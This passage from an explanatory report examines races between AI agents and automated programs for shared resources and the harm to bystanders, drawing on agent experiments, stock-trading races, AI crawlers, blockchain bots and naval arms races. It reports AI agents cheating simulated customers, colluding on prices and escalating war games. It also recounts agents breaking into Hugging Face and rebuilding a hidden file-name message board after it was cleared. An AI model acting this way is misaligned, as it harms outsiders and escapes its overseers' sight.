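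The rivals were also often copies of one model, and copies behave very similarly. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a new branch of a software project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on one strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly lowered their scores. Similarity could make a truce easier, because an agent that thinks of a fair compromise can reasonably expect its copies to accept it. Mythos 5's 98 percent might therefore be lower against models from other companies.

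Payne's games offer weak evidence that a model can escalate even against a copy of itself. The game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by turn 4 and was over by turn 7, while the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted the full 40 turns. There was only one such game for each model, so either result could be a fluke. Vending-Bench Arena and Payne's other 18 games are more useful for predicting clashes between agents from different companies, though agents don't compete for computing power in either.

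None of the tests included real bystanders. No real people depended on the program that the three Claude agents fought over or lived in the countries that went to war. Their absence could affect both the agents' behaviour and what researchers can measure. In one vending-machine simulation, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that thinks this way might treat real customers better, or it might treat them just as badly if it wrongly believed they were simulated.

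## Do more capable agents share a limited supply better?

In one run of Anthropic's job-queue test, agents that couldn't coordinate sent about 20,000 requests for every job the system accepted. An agent alone on such a system might need only one request per job. If a second agent starts asking every minute, the first will often miss the next free slot unless it asks about as often, and then the second has the same problem. If the system picks a request at random for each slot, this is Tullock's raffle, with requests as tickets. When every agent doubles its requests, their chances stay the same but the system must handle twice the traffic. In a raffle with many players, the total number of tickets approaches the value of the prize divided by the cost of a ticket. That would give 20,000 requests per job if each request cost 1/20,000 of the job's value, and a request from a simple program may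 well cost less. A bystander who sends the same system one request by hand would have almost no chance of getting through.

Anthropic doesn't report which model it used or how the agents arrived at that rate, so the test can't show whether more capable agents would have shared the system better. Other experiments from 2026 compare models, prompts, levels of scarcity and group sizes. Greater capability helped in some of them, made no clear difference in others, and sometimes made the shortage worse.

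### Five services on one server

The five services in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* share a server that can deliver 20 units of computing power per round. Each service requests between 2 and 8 units. If the total is more than 20, the server multiplies every request by (20/total)².

If all five agents ask for 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one then asks for 8, it gets 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8. If all of them ask for 8, each gets 2, and half of the server's capacity goes to waste. Asking for 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others do. An agent that cares only about its own output should therefore always ask for 8, and better reasoning would only make it more certain of that.

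The experiment tested three prompts, running each one three times for five rounds. One told the agents to put their own quality first, one told them to put staying within capacity first, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The agents lost the most computing power when they put their own quality first. The other two prompts reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, even though the agents saw a report on the losses after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back. Because only the wording of the prompts changed, the experiment provides little evidence about capability. The services' users would get worse results. A bystander would be another customer on the same server who has no agent asking for more computing power.

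In another experiment in the same paper, agents A, B and C queued for one graphics processor. Each had a job with a 6-hour stage followed by a 4-hour stage, and only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six trials and never moved B. When the favour was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 hours, and B couldn't finish its job.

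A and C coordinated well enough to finish two jobs, at B's expense. Although this looks like a failure to share, nobody would have finished under the original queue, because the three first stages would have taken 18 hours and left too little time for anyone to complete a second stage. When each favour cost $80, A had no reason to pay for another once its own job was done, so neither B nor C finished.

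### A reserve that refills

Unlike overuse of a server, which ends when the requests stop, overuse of a fishery or a battery leaves less for later. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues looked for the point at which this failure begins.

Four copies of one model each managed an electricity supply that produced a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night. An agent could store its surplus, give some to a shared reserve, cut its own use or draw on the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others took. They were told to keep their own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's later capacity for everyone. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents didn't know this.

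The reserve can hold K = 60 kWh and starts half full. When it contains S kWh, it refills each round by

rS(1 − S/K)

The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, gaining rK/4 per round, where r is the refill rate and K is the reserve's capacity. The four agents together needed 11 kWh per round beyond their own surplus. The main comparison varied only r, which set the peak refill at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round, so demand was 80, 100, 110 or 120 percent of peak refill.

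The table shows how far the reserve fell below its fastest-refilling level, averaged over each run and then over ten runs.

| Model | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% | 120%, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% | 10% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% | 58% |

All three models began to drain the reserve once demand passed peak refill. When demand was 120 percent of peak refill and the models did little reasoning, they nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Faster refilling didn't help when the researchers raised demand to match, so the ratio of demand to refill seems to matter more than the refill speed.

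At 120 percent, the agents could have kept the reserve at its starting level by each giving up about 5 percent of their night-time needs. Ignoring wear on the battery, this comes to 1.83 kWh per round between them, or less than half a kWh each. In the first 12 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini's requests averaged only 4 percent more than peak refill, yet it emptied the reserve in every run. Small excesses add up because the reserve refills more slowly once it is less than half full. At 10 kWh, it regains only about 5 kWh per round.

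Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what would happen if each agent cared only about its own supply. Such agents preserve the reserve if each round counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, but drain it almost exactly as Grok did if each round counts for 90 percent as much. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. A shortage 12 rounds away matters 54 percent as much as one today at the first rate and 28 percent as much at the second. The models acted as though they gave little weight to later rounds, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

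The last column of the table is a fairly good test of capability, because it compares the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but had no clear effect on the other two models. An agent drawing on this reserve can benefit from thinking further ahead, because a sufficiently patient agent would conserve energy even if it cared only about itself.

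When the reserve ran short, the agents took power from the public grid, whose other customers would be the bystanders. At 120 percent, they took an average of 17 to 40 kWh per run, depending on the model, compared with less than 7 kWh at 100 percent. Even at 120 percent, the grid supplied only about 2 to 4 percent of the 960 kWh that the four agents needed at night over a run, although nearly all of it came in the second half. The study doesn't model how the extra demand would affect the grid.

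### Guessing whether there will be room

In the El Farol Bar problem, people want to go to a bar only if it won't be crowded, and each has to decide without knowing who else will go. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested a version of this problem on groups of three or four agents. In each round, an agent either requested one unit of a resource or held back. It gained a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity and recent demand but couldn't communicate.

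With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 percent. If every agent had flipped a coin, the figure would have been 31.25 percent.

The coin flip is a hard standard to meet for agents that are trying to score points. An agent facing three coin-flippers wins half the time if it always makes a request, but only one time in eight if it always holds back. It therefore scores best by always making a request, which causes more overloads.

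To find an equilibrium, suppose each agent makes a request with probability p. A request wins if at most one of the other three agents also makes one, which has probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)². Holding back wins only if all three others make requests, with probability p³. These probabilities are equal when p is about 0.65, and the system then overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as independent, self-interested players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Much of the gap between the models and the coin flip could come from the scoring rule.

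The difference between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. When groups of three agents, all using larger models, shared a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 percent. That 64-point difference is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models.

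Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It places 19 of the 20 larger-model agents from groups of four in a category whose members took part in an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. If the system overloaded in 72.5 percent of rounds, and at least three of the four agents made requests each time, agents should have taken part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average.

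Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason more alike and so make requests at the same time. Their personality tests suggest a simpler problem, because most groups made far too many requests although the agents' choices showed little correlation from round to round. Optimistic agents asked for the resource about nine times out of ten, which would cause frequent overloads even if they chose independently.

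*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied the capacity shared by seven agents from one to six units. The agents ran on very small, old models, such as GPT-2. Each model predicted the next round's demand, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of making a request. In the more sophisticated versions, agents also learned whether to follow or oppose their model's prediction, and in one version they formed groups with similar agents.

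When capacity was below about half the number of agents, requesting at random performed best, with each agent's probability of requesting set to capacity divided by the number of agents. With capacity for five of the seven agents, the most sophisticated agents almost never overloaded the system, while random requests would have overloaded it in about 36 percent of rounds. The agents tended to split into two opposing groups of three, with one left over. When one group made requests, the other usually held back, so demand stayed around three or four units, which is well within a capacity of five but overloads a capacity of two.

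Johnson applies this to seven electric cars at two charging stations, and recommends giving the cars simple, identical software. The recommendation depends on someone working out the right odds for the coin flip in advance. It also rests on comparing a coin flip with learning agents, which doesn't show that a weaker language model would beat a stronger one. A driver whose ordinary car needs the same charger would be a bystander.

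Johnson also reports that some individuals did very well while the system failed. With a capacity of one, the system overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, but agents that followed their model's predictions and belonged to a group won 84.2 percent of the time. However, holding back during an overload also counted as a win. Since there was room in only 8.5 percent of rounds, these agents must have won mostly by going without the resource.

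### Groups of up to 256 agents

Asking a language model to make every decision becomes expensive in a large group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had six models write strategies in advance. Some prompts asked for a "collective" strategy and others for an "exploitative" one. The strategies were then turned into short programs, which played in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 and couldn't communicate.

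In the common-pool game, n agents share a stock of 4n units for 20 rounds. A restrained agent takes a fraction 1/(2n) of the stock each round, and a greedy one takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains after each round and grows back to its full size, so each agent gets 2 units per round, or 40 in total. If everyone is greedy, each agent gets 4 units in the first round and nothing afterwards.

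Larger groups have a harder time because each agent has less effect on the stock. Starting from a full stock, one greedy agent in a group of four reduces the next round's stock by 16 percent. In a group of 256, the reduction is only 0.2 percent, though the greedy agent still takes twice as much as each of the others. All the models did worse in this game as groups grew, except that Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved the best possible result at every group size when every agent had a collective prompt.

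With mostly exploitative prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result. The older, less capable Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. But Mistral's collective and exploitative strategies were almost the same, and Llama's differed only slightly. These two models probably did less damage because they were worse at following an instruction to exploit others. If so, the harm came from the prompt, and greater capability made the prompt more effective.

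Capability can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, cooperated fairly well in another game even when every prompt was exploitative. In that game, the researchers doubled players' contributions and split the total equally among the group.

GPT-5 Mini failed in a different way in a game where half of the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. Some of its strategies assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, and punished anyone who didn't follow it. The prompt had ruled out such schedules because the other players had no way of knowing about them. GPT-5 Mini's results were very poor in groups of 16 or more. A rota might have worked if the agents could have agreed on it first.

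Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users whose agents earned more. In the common-pool game, collective strategies were the most common at the end of all 100 simulations with groups of four, and users captured 73 percent of the available benefit. With groups of 64, exploitative strategies were the most common in all 100, and users captured 5 percent. So even if a model can share well, its users may have little reason to ask it to. One of the paper's examples is an online service that many AI models use and that accepts a limited number of requests. Someone who uses the same service through an ordinary program would be a bystander.

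### When capability helps

More capable agents are most likely to share well when restraint serves their own interest and they only need to recognise this. This was true of the energy reserve, where more reasoning helped one model out of three. On the five-service server, an agent that understood its own interest would ask for the maximum, so a more capable agent would share better only if its instructions or training made it care about the others.

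These differences matter less when supply is ample. No model drained the energy reserve when demand was 80 percent of peak refill. But the two thresholds for scarcity measure different things. The reserve's threshold was the point where demand exceeded what could grow back, while the threshold in Johnson's game was a capacity of about half the group. Agents in that game didn't constantly need the resource, because the game rewarded them equally for using it and for correctly avoiding it. Hospital monitors that must all send data couldn't take turns as easily, so the same capacity might be too little for them.

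Lack of communication might explain why so many groups failed, but it can't by itself explain the differences between models, because the rules were the same for all of them. An Anthropic experiment provides some evidence on what happens when agents can talk. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models completed most of theirs.

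Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview managed this mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while its agents also worked on the same files. These results are better evidence of coordination than of sharing a limited supply, because code doesn't run out when several agents use it. Agents can also avoid conflict by working on separate files, an option that five services needing the same server don't have.

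## How have automated races harmed or helped outsiders?

The experiments with language-model agents had almost no real bystanders. On stock exchanges, websites and blockchains, races between simpler programs have affected other people for years, and researchers have measured some of the harm. These races are an imperfect guide to races between AI agents, because most of the programs follow fixed rules and people often decide how much to spend on them. But a flooded server slows down for its other users whether the requests come from a simple program or a language model.

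### How a race reaches outsiders

Outsiders may pay more for things the rivals also buy, such as chips or electricity. Where access is free, they wait longer instead, because a server busy with the rivals' requests responds more slowly to everyone. Power plants that supply the rivals' machines can pollute the air for people living nearby. Attacks can hit the wrong target or spread, as the self-copying code in Anthropic's three-agent fight might have done on a machine connected to others. Defences can burden people who never attacked anyone, such as readers who have to pass a test before opening a web page.

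Higher prices differ from the other ways races affect outsiders because somebody receives the extra money. Suppose a town has 100 servers for rent at 1 each, and 100 local businesses rent one each. Two racing agents then rent 20 of them, which pushes the price up to 1.40. The 80 businesses that keep their servers pay 0.40 more each, or 32 in total. The other 20 businesses each save the rent of 1 but give up a server worth 1.20 to them on average, so they lose an average of 0.20 each, or 4 in total.

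If the agents instead tie up 20 servers without paying, by flooding them with requests, the price still rises to 1.40 because only 80 servers are left to rent. The businesses lose the same 36.

| | Agents rent 20 servers | Agents flood 20 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that rent | −36 | −36 |
| Server owners | +40 | +12 |
| Racing agents | −28 | 0 |
| Total | −24 | −24 |

In both cases the real loss is 24, the value of the 20 servers to the businesses that gave them up. The 32 that the remaining businesses pay in higher rent goes to the server owners, who are also outsiders. Outsiders as a group come out 4 ahead when the agents pay rent, since the agents then bear the loss, but outsiders bear all of it when the agents flood the servers.

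Economists call harm that works only through prices a *pecuniary externality*. It can be serious for the people who pay, and it may be unfair if many small businesses end up paying one rich landlord, but it isn't waste. The earlier formula for outside harm, eV/(2c), fits the flooded servers better than the rented ones because it includes the damage from each unit of effort but not any payment outsiders receive.

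### The race to trade on stale prices

The best-measured race takes place on stock exchanges. Trading firms post standing offers to buy and sell a share, and earn the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. When news changes the share's value, those offers are briefly out of date, or *stale*. The firm that posted them rushes to cancel them, while other firms rush to trade at the old prices first, a practice traders call *sniping*.

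Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when the price of a closely related fund jumps, so that the share is now worth £10.05. Anyone who buys at £10.00 gains 5 pence at the firm's expense. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed that this profit is available even if every firm has the same equipment and sees the news at the same instant, because an exchange handles orders one at a time. Firms therefore have a reason to pay for tiny gains in speed.

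Ordinary investors end up paying for the prize in each race. Suppose five equally fast firms compete in races worth £2 each, with one posting offers and four trying to snipe them. The posting firm cancels in time in only one race in five, so it loses £1.60 per race on average, and each sniper gains 40 pence. No firm will post offers unless that pays as well as sniping. The posting firm therefore needs to earn £2 per race from its other customers, £1.60 to cover its losses and 40 pence to match the snipers. If it makes 100 ordinary trades for every race, each of those trades costs an investor 2 pence extra.

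These races were hard to study because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, for 350 large companies' shares over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in total. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

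The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange put it first. Races made up 22 percent of trading volume, or 44 percent under the broadest definition of a race. Six firms accounted for 82 percent of the wins and 87 percent of the losses.

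The average race was worth only about £2, but there were a great many. Together, the races added about 53 pence to the cost of a £10,000 trade made outside them, on which an investor paid a little over £3 for the spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce this cost by 17 percent. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide, they estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year, or from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They think the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when they save, but significant for large investors.

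The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount wasted. The fast firms' profits are a transfer from other investors. Their spending on microwave links, undersea cables, rooftops near exchanges and skilled engineers is a real loss to the extent that their gains in speed cancel out. The study doesn't separate the two. In the all-pay auction described earlier, the rivals' total spending would equal the whole prize, but a few firms that keep winning may well keep part of it as profit. This is also partly a race between companies, because people decide whether to buy a faster link.

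The main defense of fast traders is that they help investors by narrowing spreads. Aquilina and colleagues agree that trading became cheaper as computers replaced people on trading floors. But most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. The six leading firms took about 80 percent of the offers accepted in races and supplied 42 percent of them.

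The reply compares today's markets with markets run by people, but the 17 percent estimate is relative to equally automated markets that don't reward tiny speed advantages, such as those that hold frequent batch auctions. Investors could have gained a lot from automation and still be losing money to the race. There is less evidence about recent years. Aquilina and colleagues put the worldwide prize at $7 billion for 2020, but they did so by applying the patterns from 2015 to a year of unusually heavy and volatile trading.

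### Crawlers and website defences

A *crawler* is a program that reads web pages automatically. AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training their models and to look up information. Many websites try to keep crawlers out, and some crawlers try to get around the defences. A website starts as a bystander to the companies' competition for data and becomes the crawlers' rival once it tries to keep them out, but its readers remain bystanders.

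In December 2024, staff at a university library began reporting that their online catalogue was under heavy load and its queue was full. Panitch (2025), in *Library IT vs. the AI bots*, describes this as the first sign of an unprecedented attack. In a survey described in The Living Library's *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums*, 39 of 43 institutions reported a recent rise in traffic. Of those 39, 27 blamed crawlers collecting AI training data and another 7 thought such crawlers might be contributing. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, so these shares may be too high for libraries in general.

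*Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline?* (2025), a Scholarly Kitchen interview about the survey, reports that a swarm of crawlers first slows a server for ordinary users and can then knock it offline. The server recovers when the swarm moves on, but staff have to deal with complaints and prepare for the next one. Some institutions may not have noticed their first swarms, because many web analytics programs leave out bots.

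The problem has continued into late 2026. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reports that crawlers are slowing or crashing academic library sites. *Infoscience facing AI bots* (EPFL, 2026) describes several months of massive bot traffic that disrupted access to the Swiss university's publications archive and forced the university to add protections. EPFL says the traffic is "probably" linked to AI.

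Small websites can have even more lopsided traffic. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a year of fighting crawlers on a database of charitable donors with 1.5 million pages. Bots loaded 214 pages for every page a person loaded. On one day the site received 3.6 million requests from Chinese bots, or about 42 a second. Amazon's AI search crawler read 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the site every 13 days, and never sent it a visitor. These are one site owner's figures, and other sites may differ a lot. The owner counted 35,000 visits by Anthropic's crawlers for each reader they sent, but Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, gives a general figure of about 3,000.

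Search engine crawlers also use a site's capacity, but they help people find the site. Information Today calls that relationship symbiotic, and says that newer bot traffic has grown heavy enough to slow sites for actual users. Those users get nothing in return, and the slowdown itself benefits no one else.

The case of Xe Iaso, a software developer who ran a small site for storing code, shows how crawlers and site owners escalate against each other. According to *AI Web Crawlers Force Website Operators to Take Extreme Defensive Measures*, Amazon's crawlers flooded the site and caused repeated outages. They got past ordinary blocks by giving false names and switching between home internet addresses. Iaso then wrote Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's computer solve a puzzle before it can open a page. Some other site owners block entire countries. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Have You Proved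 You're Human Today?* (2025) reports that each home-made defence libraries use works only for a while, which pushes libraries towards expensive outside protection.

Computing puzzles are meant to burden crawlers more than readers because crawlers open far more pages. Suppose each page's puzzle takes one second of processor time. A reader who opens ten pages waits ten seconds. A crawler that reads 117,000 pages a day needs about 32.5 hours of processor time, which two processors can supply. A rich company could afford that, while a reader with an old phone might wait much longer than a second for each page.

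CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from programs, can still work if crawlers don't try to solve them. Visitors to PatronView's site solve only 0.24 percent of its CAPTCHAs, and the owner says the bots don't try. If crawlers began to solve them routinely, site owners would have to make them harder, and readers would have to solve the harder tests too.

Websites' defences against AI bots can also harm people who never visit those sites. In June 2026, Techdirt reported that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting access by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages. Major publishers had begun blocking it earlier because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the archive. A historian could lose access to a deleted story even though neither the historian nor the archive had overloaded a site. Tori Noble, also writing for Techdirt,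 argues that journalists, researchers and price-comparison tools need automated access to the web, but accepts that AI bots can slow sites or take them offline.

The race didn't cause all of this harm. A single AI company with no rivals would still want to copy much of the web, and its crawlers could still overload a small server. This part of the problem is closer to overuse of a shared resource. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that took down small code-hosting sites while competing for training data, but they don't estimate how much of the traffic came from competition. The puzzles and many of the blocks are easier to attribute to a race, because site owners added them in response to crawlers that had got past earlier defences.

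### Bidding wars between blockchain bots

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, the computing each transaction needs is measured in *gas*, and the sender offers a price per unit. In 2019, the operators who added transactions to the record, called miners, generally put those with the highest offers first. Exchanges on the blockchain sometimes quote different prices for the same asset. A bot can profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one (*arbitrage*), but only if it trades before other bots do.

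*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) records one of these races from November 2018. Someone had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, apparently by mistake. Whoever filled the order first could gain 0.79 of Ethereum's currency, ether, or about $267. Two bots competed for it, placing 42 and 43 bids in under 14 seconds. Their bids rose from 25 to 134 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas within five seconds. A miner accepted the bid of 134, but the bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds and reached 8,856 gwei.

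The losing bot also had to pay, because its failed transaction used some gas. The winner paid about $5 and the loser about $1.50, together only 2.5 percent of the prize. They could have paid much more if a miner had accepted the later bids. As in Shubik's dollar auction, a bot could lose less money by paying more than the prize was worth than by losing the auction. At one point, a bot raised its offer from 5,835 to 7,716 gwei. Winning at the higher price would have cost it 0.87 ether, for a net loss of about 0.08, while losing at the lower price would have cost it about 0.20.

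The fees went to miners, so this was mostly a transfer. The person who made the mistake lost money, but a single bot with no rivals would have taken it too. In contested races, the winning bots kept most of the gain on average. Daian and colleagues suspect the bots were holding back without an explicit agreement, which left less for the miners.

Daian and colleagues also warn of a more serious harm to outsiders. If reordering transactions is profitable enough, miners have a reason to rewrite recent parts of the transaction record and take those profits themselves, which would put everyone who relies on the record at risk. They show that the sums at stake in 2019 could have made such an attack worthwhile, but they don't report one.

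### Failed transactions that fill the network

On newer, cheaper networks, bots compete more by sending huge numbers of transactions than by raising their bids. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are *rollups*, networks that process transactions separately and then record them on Ethereum. Bots there usually can't see other people's transactions in advance, and a failed attempt costs very little. Many therefore send a constant stream of transactions that check for an opportunity as they run, and most of these transactions find none.

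*Maximal extractable value*, or MEV, is the profit available from the order of transactions. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* found that arbitrage bots, most of them using optimistic MEV, consumed 7 percent of the gas on Arbitrum, 51 percent on Base and 55 percent on Optimism in the first quarter of 2025. *MEV and The Limits of Scaling*, from Flashbots, a company that studies MEV, reports that such bots used more than half of the gas on several rollups but paid less than 10 percent of the fees. In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) put the share of fees higher, at just under a quarter, and report that only 6 to 12 percent of the attempts led to a trade.

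The largest count covers Base from June 2025 to February 2026. Wu and Öz, in *To Wait or To Probe*, found 985.6 million failed attempts and 21.4 million successful trades, or 46 failures for each success. The failures used 20.9 percent of the network's gas and the successes 1.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues explain these numbers with a model that works much like a raffle. Suppose that S attempts and one opportunity worth r fall in random order within a batch of transactions, called a block. The first attempt after the opportunity captures it. The opportunity is equally likely to fall in any of S + 1 positions, and the bots miss it only if it comes last, so they capture it with probability S/(S + 1). Each attempt therefore earns r/(S + 1) on average. If anyone can join, bots keep adding attempts until this equals the cost of an attempt, k, which gives

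S = r/k − 1

If an opportunity is worth $10 and each attempt to capture it costs 1 cent, competing bots will make 999 attempts, which together cost almost the full $10. A single bot with no rivals would stop once another attempt added less than a cent to its expected winnings. That happens at about √(r/k) − 1 attempts, where r is the value of the opportunity and k is the cost of an attempt. Here that is 31 attempts, which would still capture the opportunity 97 percent of the time, so the other 968 come from rivalry. If the cost of an attempt fell to half a cent, the bots would make 1,999 attempts and still spend about $10.

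The bots' failed attempts burden different people depending on how full the network is. When there is spare capacity, ordinary users' fees may not change, but every computer that keeps a full copy of the record has to process the failed attempts. Several companies that make blockchain records searchable, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free automated access to their data for Base because of the cost of handling so many transactions. When blocks are full, the bots displace ordinary users or push up the fees they pay. Protos' *Your L2 transaction fees are higher because of MEV spam, report* quotes Flashbots' finding of a "persistent, artificially high baseline for transaction fees". Part of that increase is a transfer to the network's operators, but when the fee makes a user give up on a transaction, the user loses the value of making it.

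Adding capacity helped ordinary users less than it might have. Base began to expand after an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024, and by June 2025 the bots' use of gas had grown 184-fold, compared with 11.4-fold for everyone else. The bots absorbed about half of the capacity that Base added through early 2025. Their share fell after Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and then raised it. It rose to about 21 percent for a time in February 2026, but was mostly below 10 percent from March to June.

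The bots also adapted when Base changed other rules. In July 2025, Base began dividing its blocks into smaller pieces, which made it harder for bots to run long searches. Many bots that relied on these searches left, and the rest searched less each time. But the average number of failed attempts per bot rose from about 72,000 to 315,000 over four weeks, so the total hardly changed. Larger prizes also attract more bots. After two new tokens launched in September 2025, the number of searching bots jumped to 220 in one week, then fell to about 35 by early October.

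Ordinary traders get some benefit from arbitrage. Some blockchain exchanges set prices by a fixed formula, and Daian and colleagues note that these exchanges need constant arbitrage to stay in line with the wider market. The successful trades provide this benefit, and the failed ones add little to it although they use 16 times as much gas.

### When rivals agree not to compete

In Anthropic's pricing test with rival selling agents, customers lost because the agents stopped competing. The test used a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. In theory, even two sellers with the same costs will drive the price down to cost, because each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other. The wholesale price in this test was 10, so in a full price war customers would have paid about 10.

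Instead, the sellers agreed on minimum prices or, when they had no private channel, matched each other's prices. One also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", which would have given each seller its own part of the market.

Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices went, but suppose the agents agreed on 15 to avoid a price war that would have lowered the price to 10. A customer who values the product at 18 still buys it but pays 5 more, which goes to the seller. A customer who values it at 13 doesn't buy it and loses the gain of 3 they would have had at 10. The truce therefore causes a real loss, because no one else receives that 3.

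Whether a truce between rivals helps or harms outsiders depends on what they were using to compete. Sellers in a price war give up money to their customers, and bots that bid for priority give it up to miners, so a truce would hurt both groups. Bots that flood a network use up capacity that other people need, so outsiders would gain if the bots agreed to send fewer transactions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

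The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed an outsider, although they were not competing with anyone. They were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to work independently. Anderson describes how they communicated through a hidden message board made of file names in an internal software system they had compromised. They called themselves a "swarm" and shared ways to break into computers. One reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the first board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

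The agents were looking for information that would help them with the test. Cooperation probably made the attack more dangerous, because agents that might have failed alone could use methods that others had found. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

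OpenAI believes its training contributed, because it had trained agents to work under a coordinating agent, which made them more willing to defer to others. Training agents to compete could cause different problems. Anderson expects that agents rewarded for their individual share of a group's success might hide their work from each other or claim credit for others' work. They might be less likely to join forces against a company like Hugging Face, but more likely to fight among themselves.

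## What did arms races between states cost people outside them?

Outsiders mostly lost money and time to the races on stock exchanges, websites and blockchains. Some races between states also killed people. States used money and materials that people needed for other things, harmed people while building and testing weapons, and may have changed the risk of war.

Bystanders are harder to identify when the rivals are states. Taxpayers who can vote out their government are like an AI agent's owner, because they have some control over the government and may benefit if it wins. People in colonies and third countries are much more clearly bystanders. Citizens whose government misleads them about a danger fall in between.

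### Britain and Germany before 1914

In 1897, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of Germany's naval office with a plan to force concessions from Britain, which had the world's largest navy. He wanted a fleet so strong that Britain couldn't destroy it without exposing itself to France and Russia, though he didn't expect it to defeat the Royal Navy. A law of 1898 paid for eleven battleships over seven years, and another in 1900 roughly doubled the planned fleet.

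Britain moved most of its ships closer to home and in 1906 launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that a leading naval handbook rated as equal to two or three ordinary ones. This partly undercut Britain's large lead, which was in older ships. Suppose Britain has 40 older battleships, Germany has 20, and one dreadnought is worth three of them. If each side builds ten dreadnoughts, Britain's strength rises to 70 and Germany's to 50, so Britain goes from being twice as strong as Germany to 1.4 times as strong. But other navies were already planning similar ships, so holding back might only have given one of them the lead.

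Tirpitz decided to match the new ships before the first was afloat, and a law of May 1906 raised spending 35 percent above the previous plan. In December 1907, the British Admiralty still proposed to slow down and build one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser the following year. Three months later, Germany raised its rate from three large ships a year to four. The Admiralty then asked for six dreadnoughts, and a public campaign demanded eight. The cabinet compromised on four at once and four more if needed, and Britain built all eight. This is unusually clear evidence of escalation, because Britain abandoned a planned slowdown after Germany began building faster.

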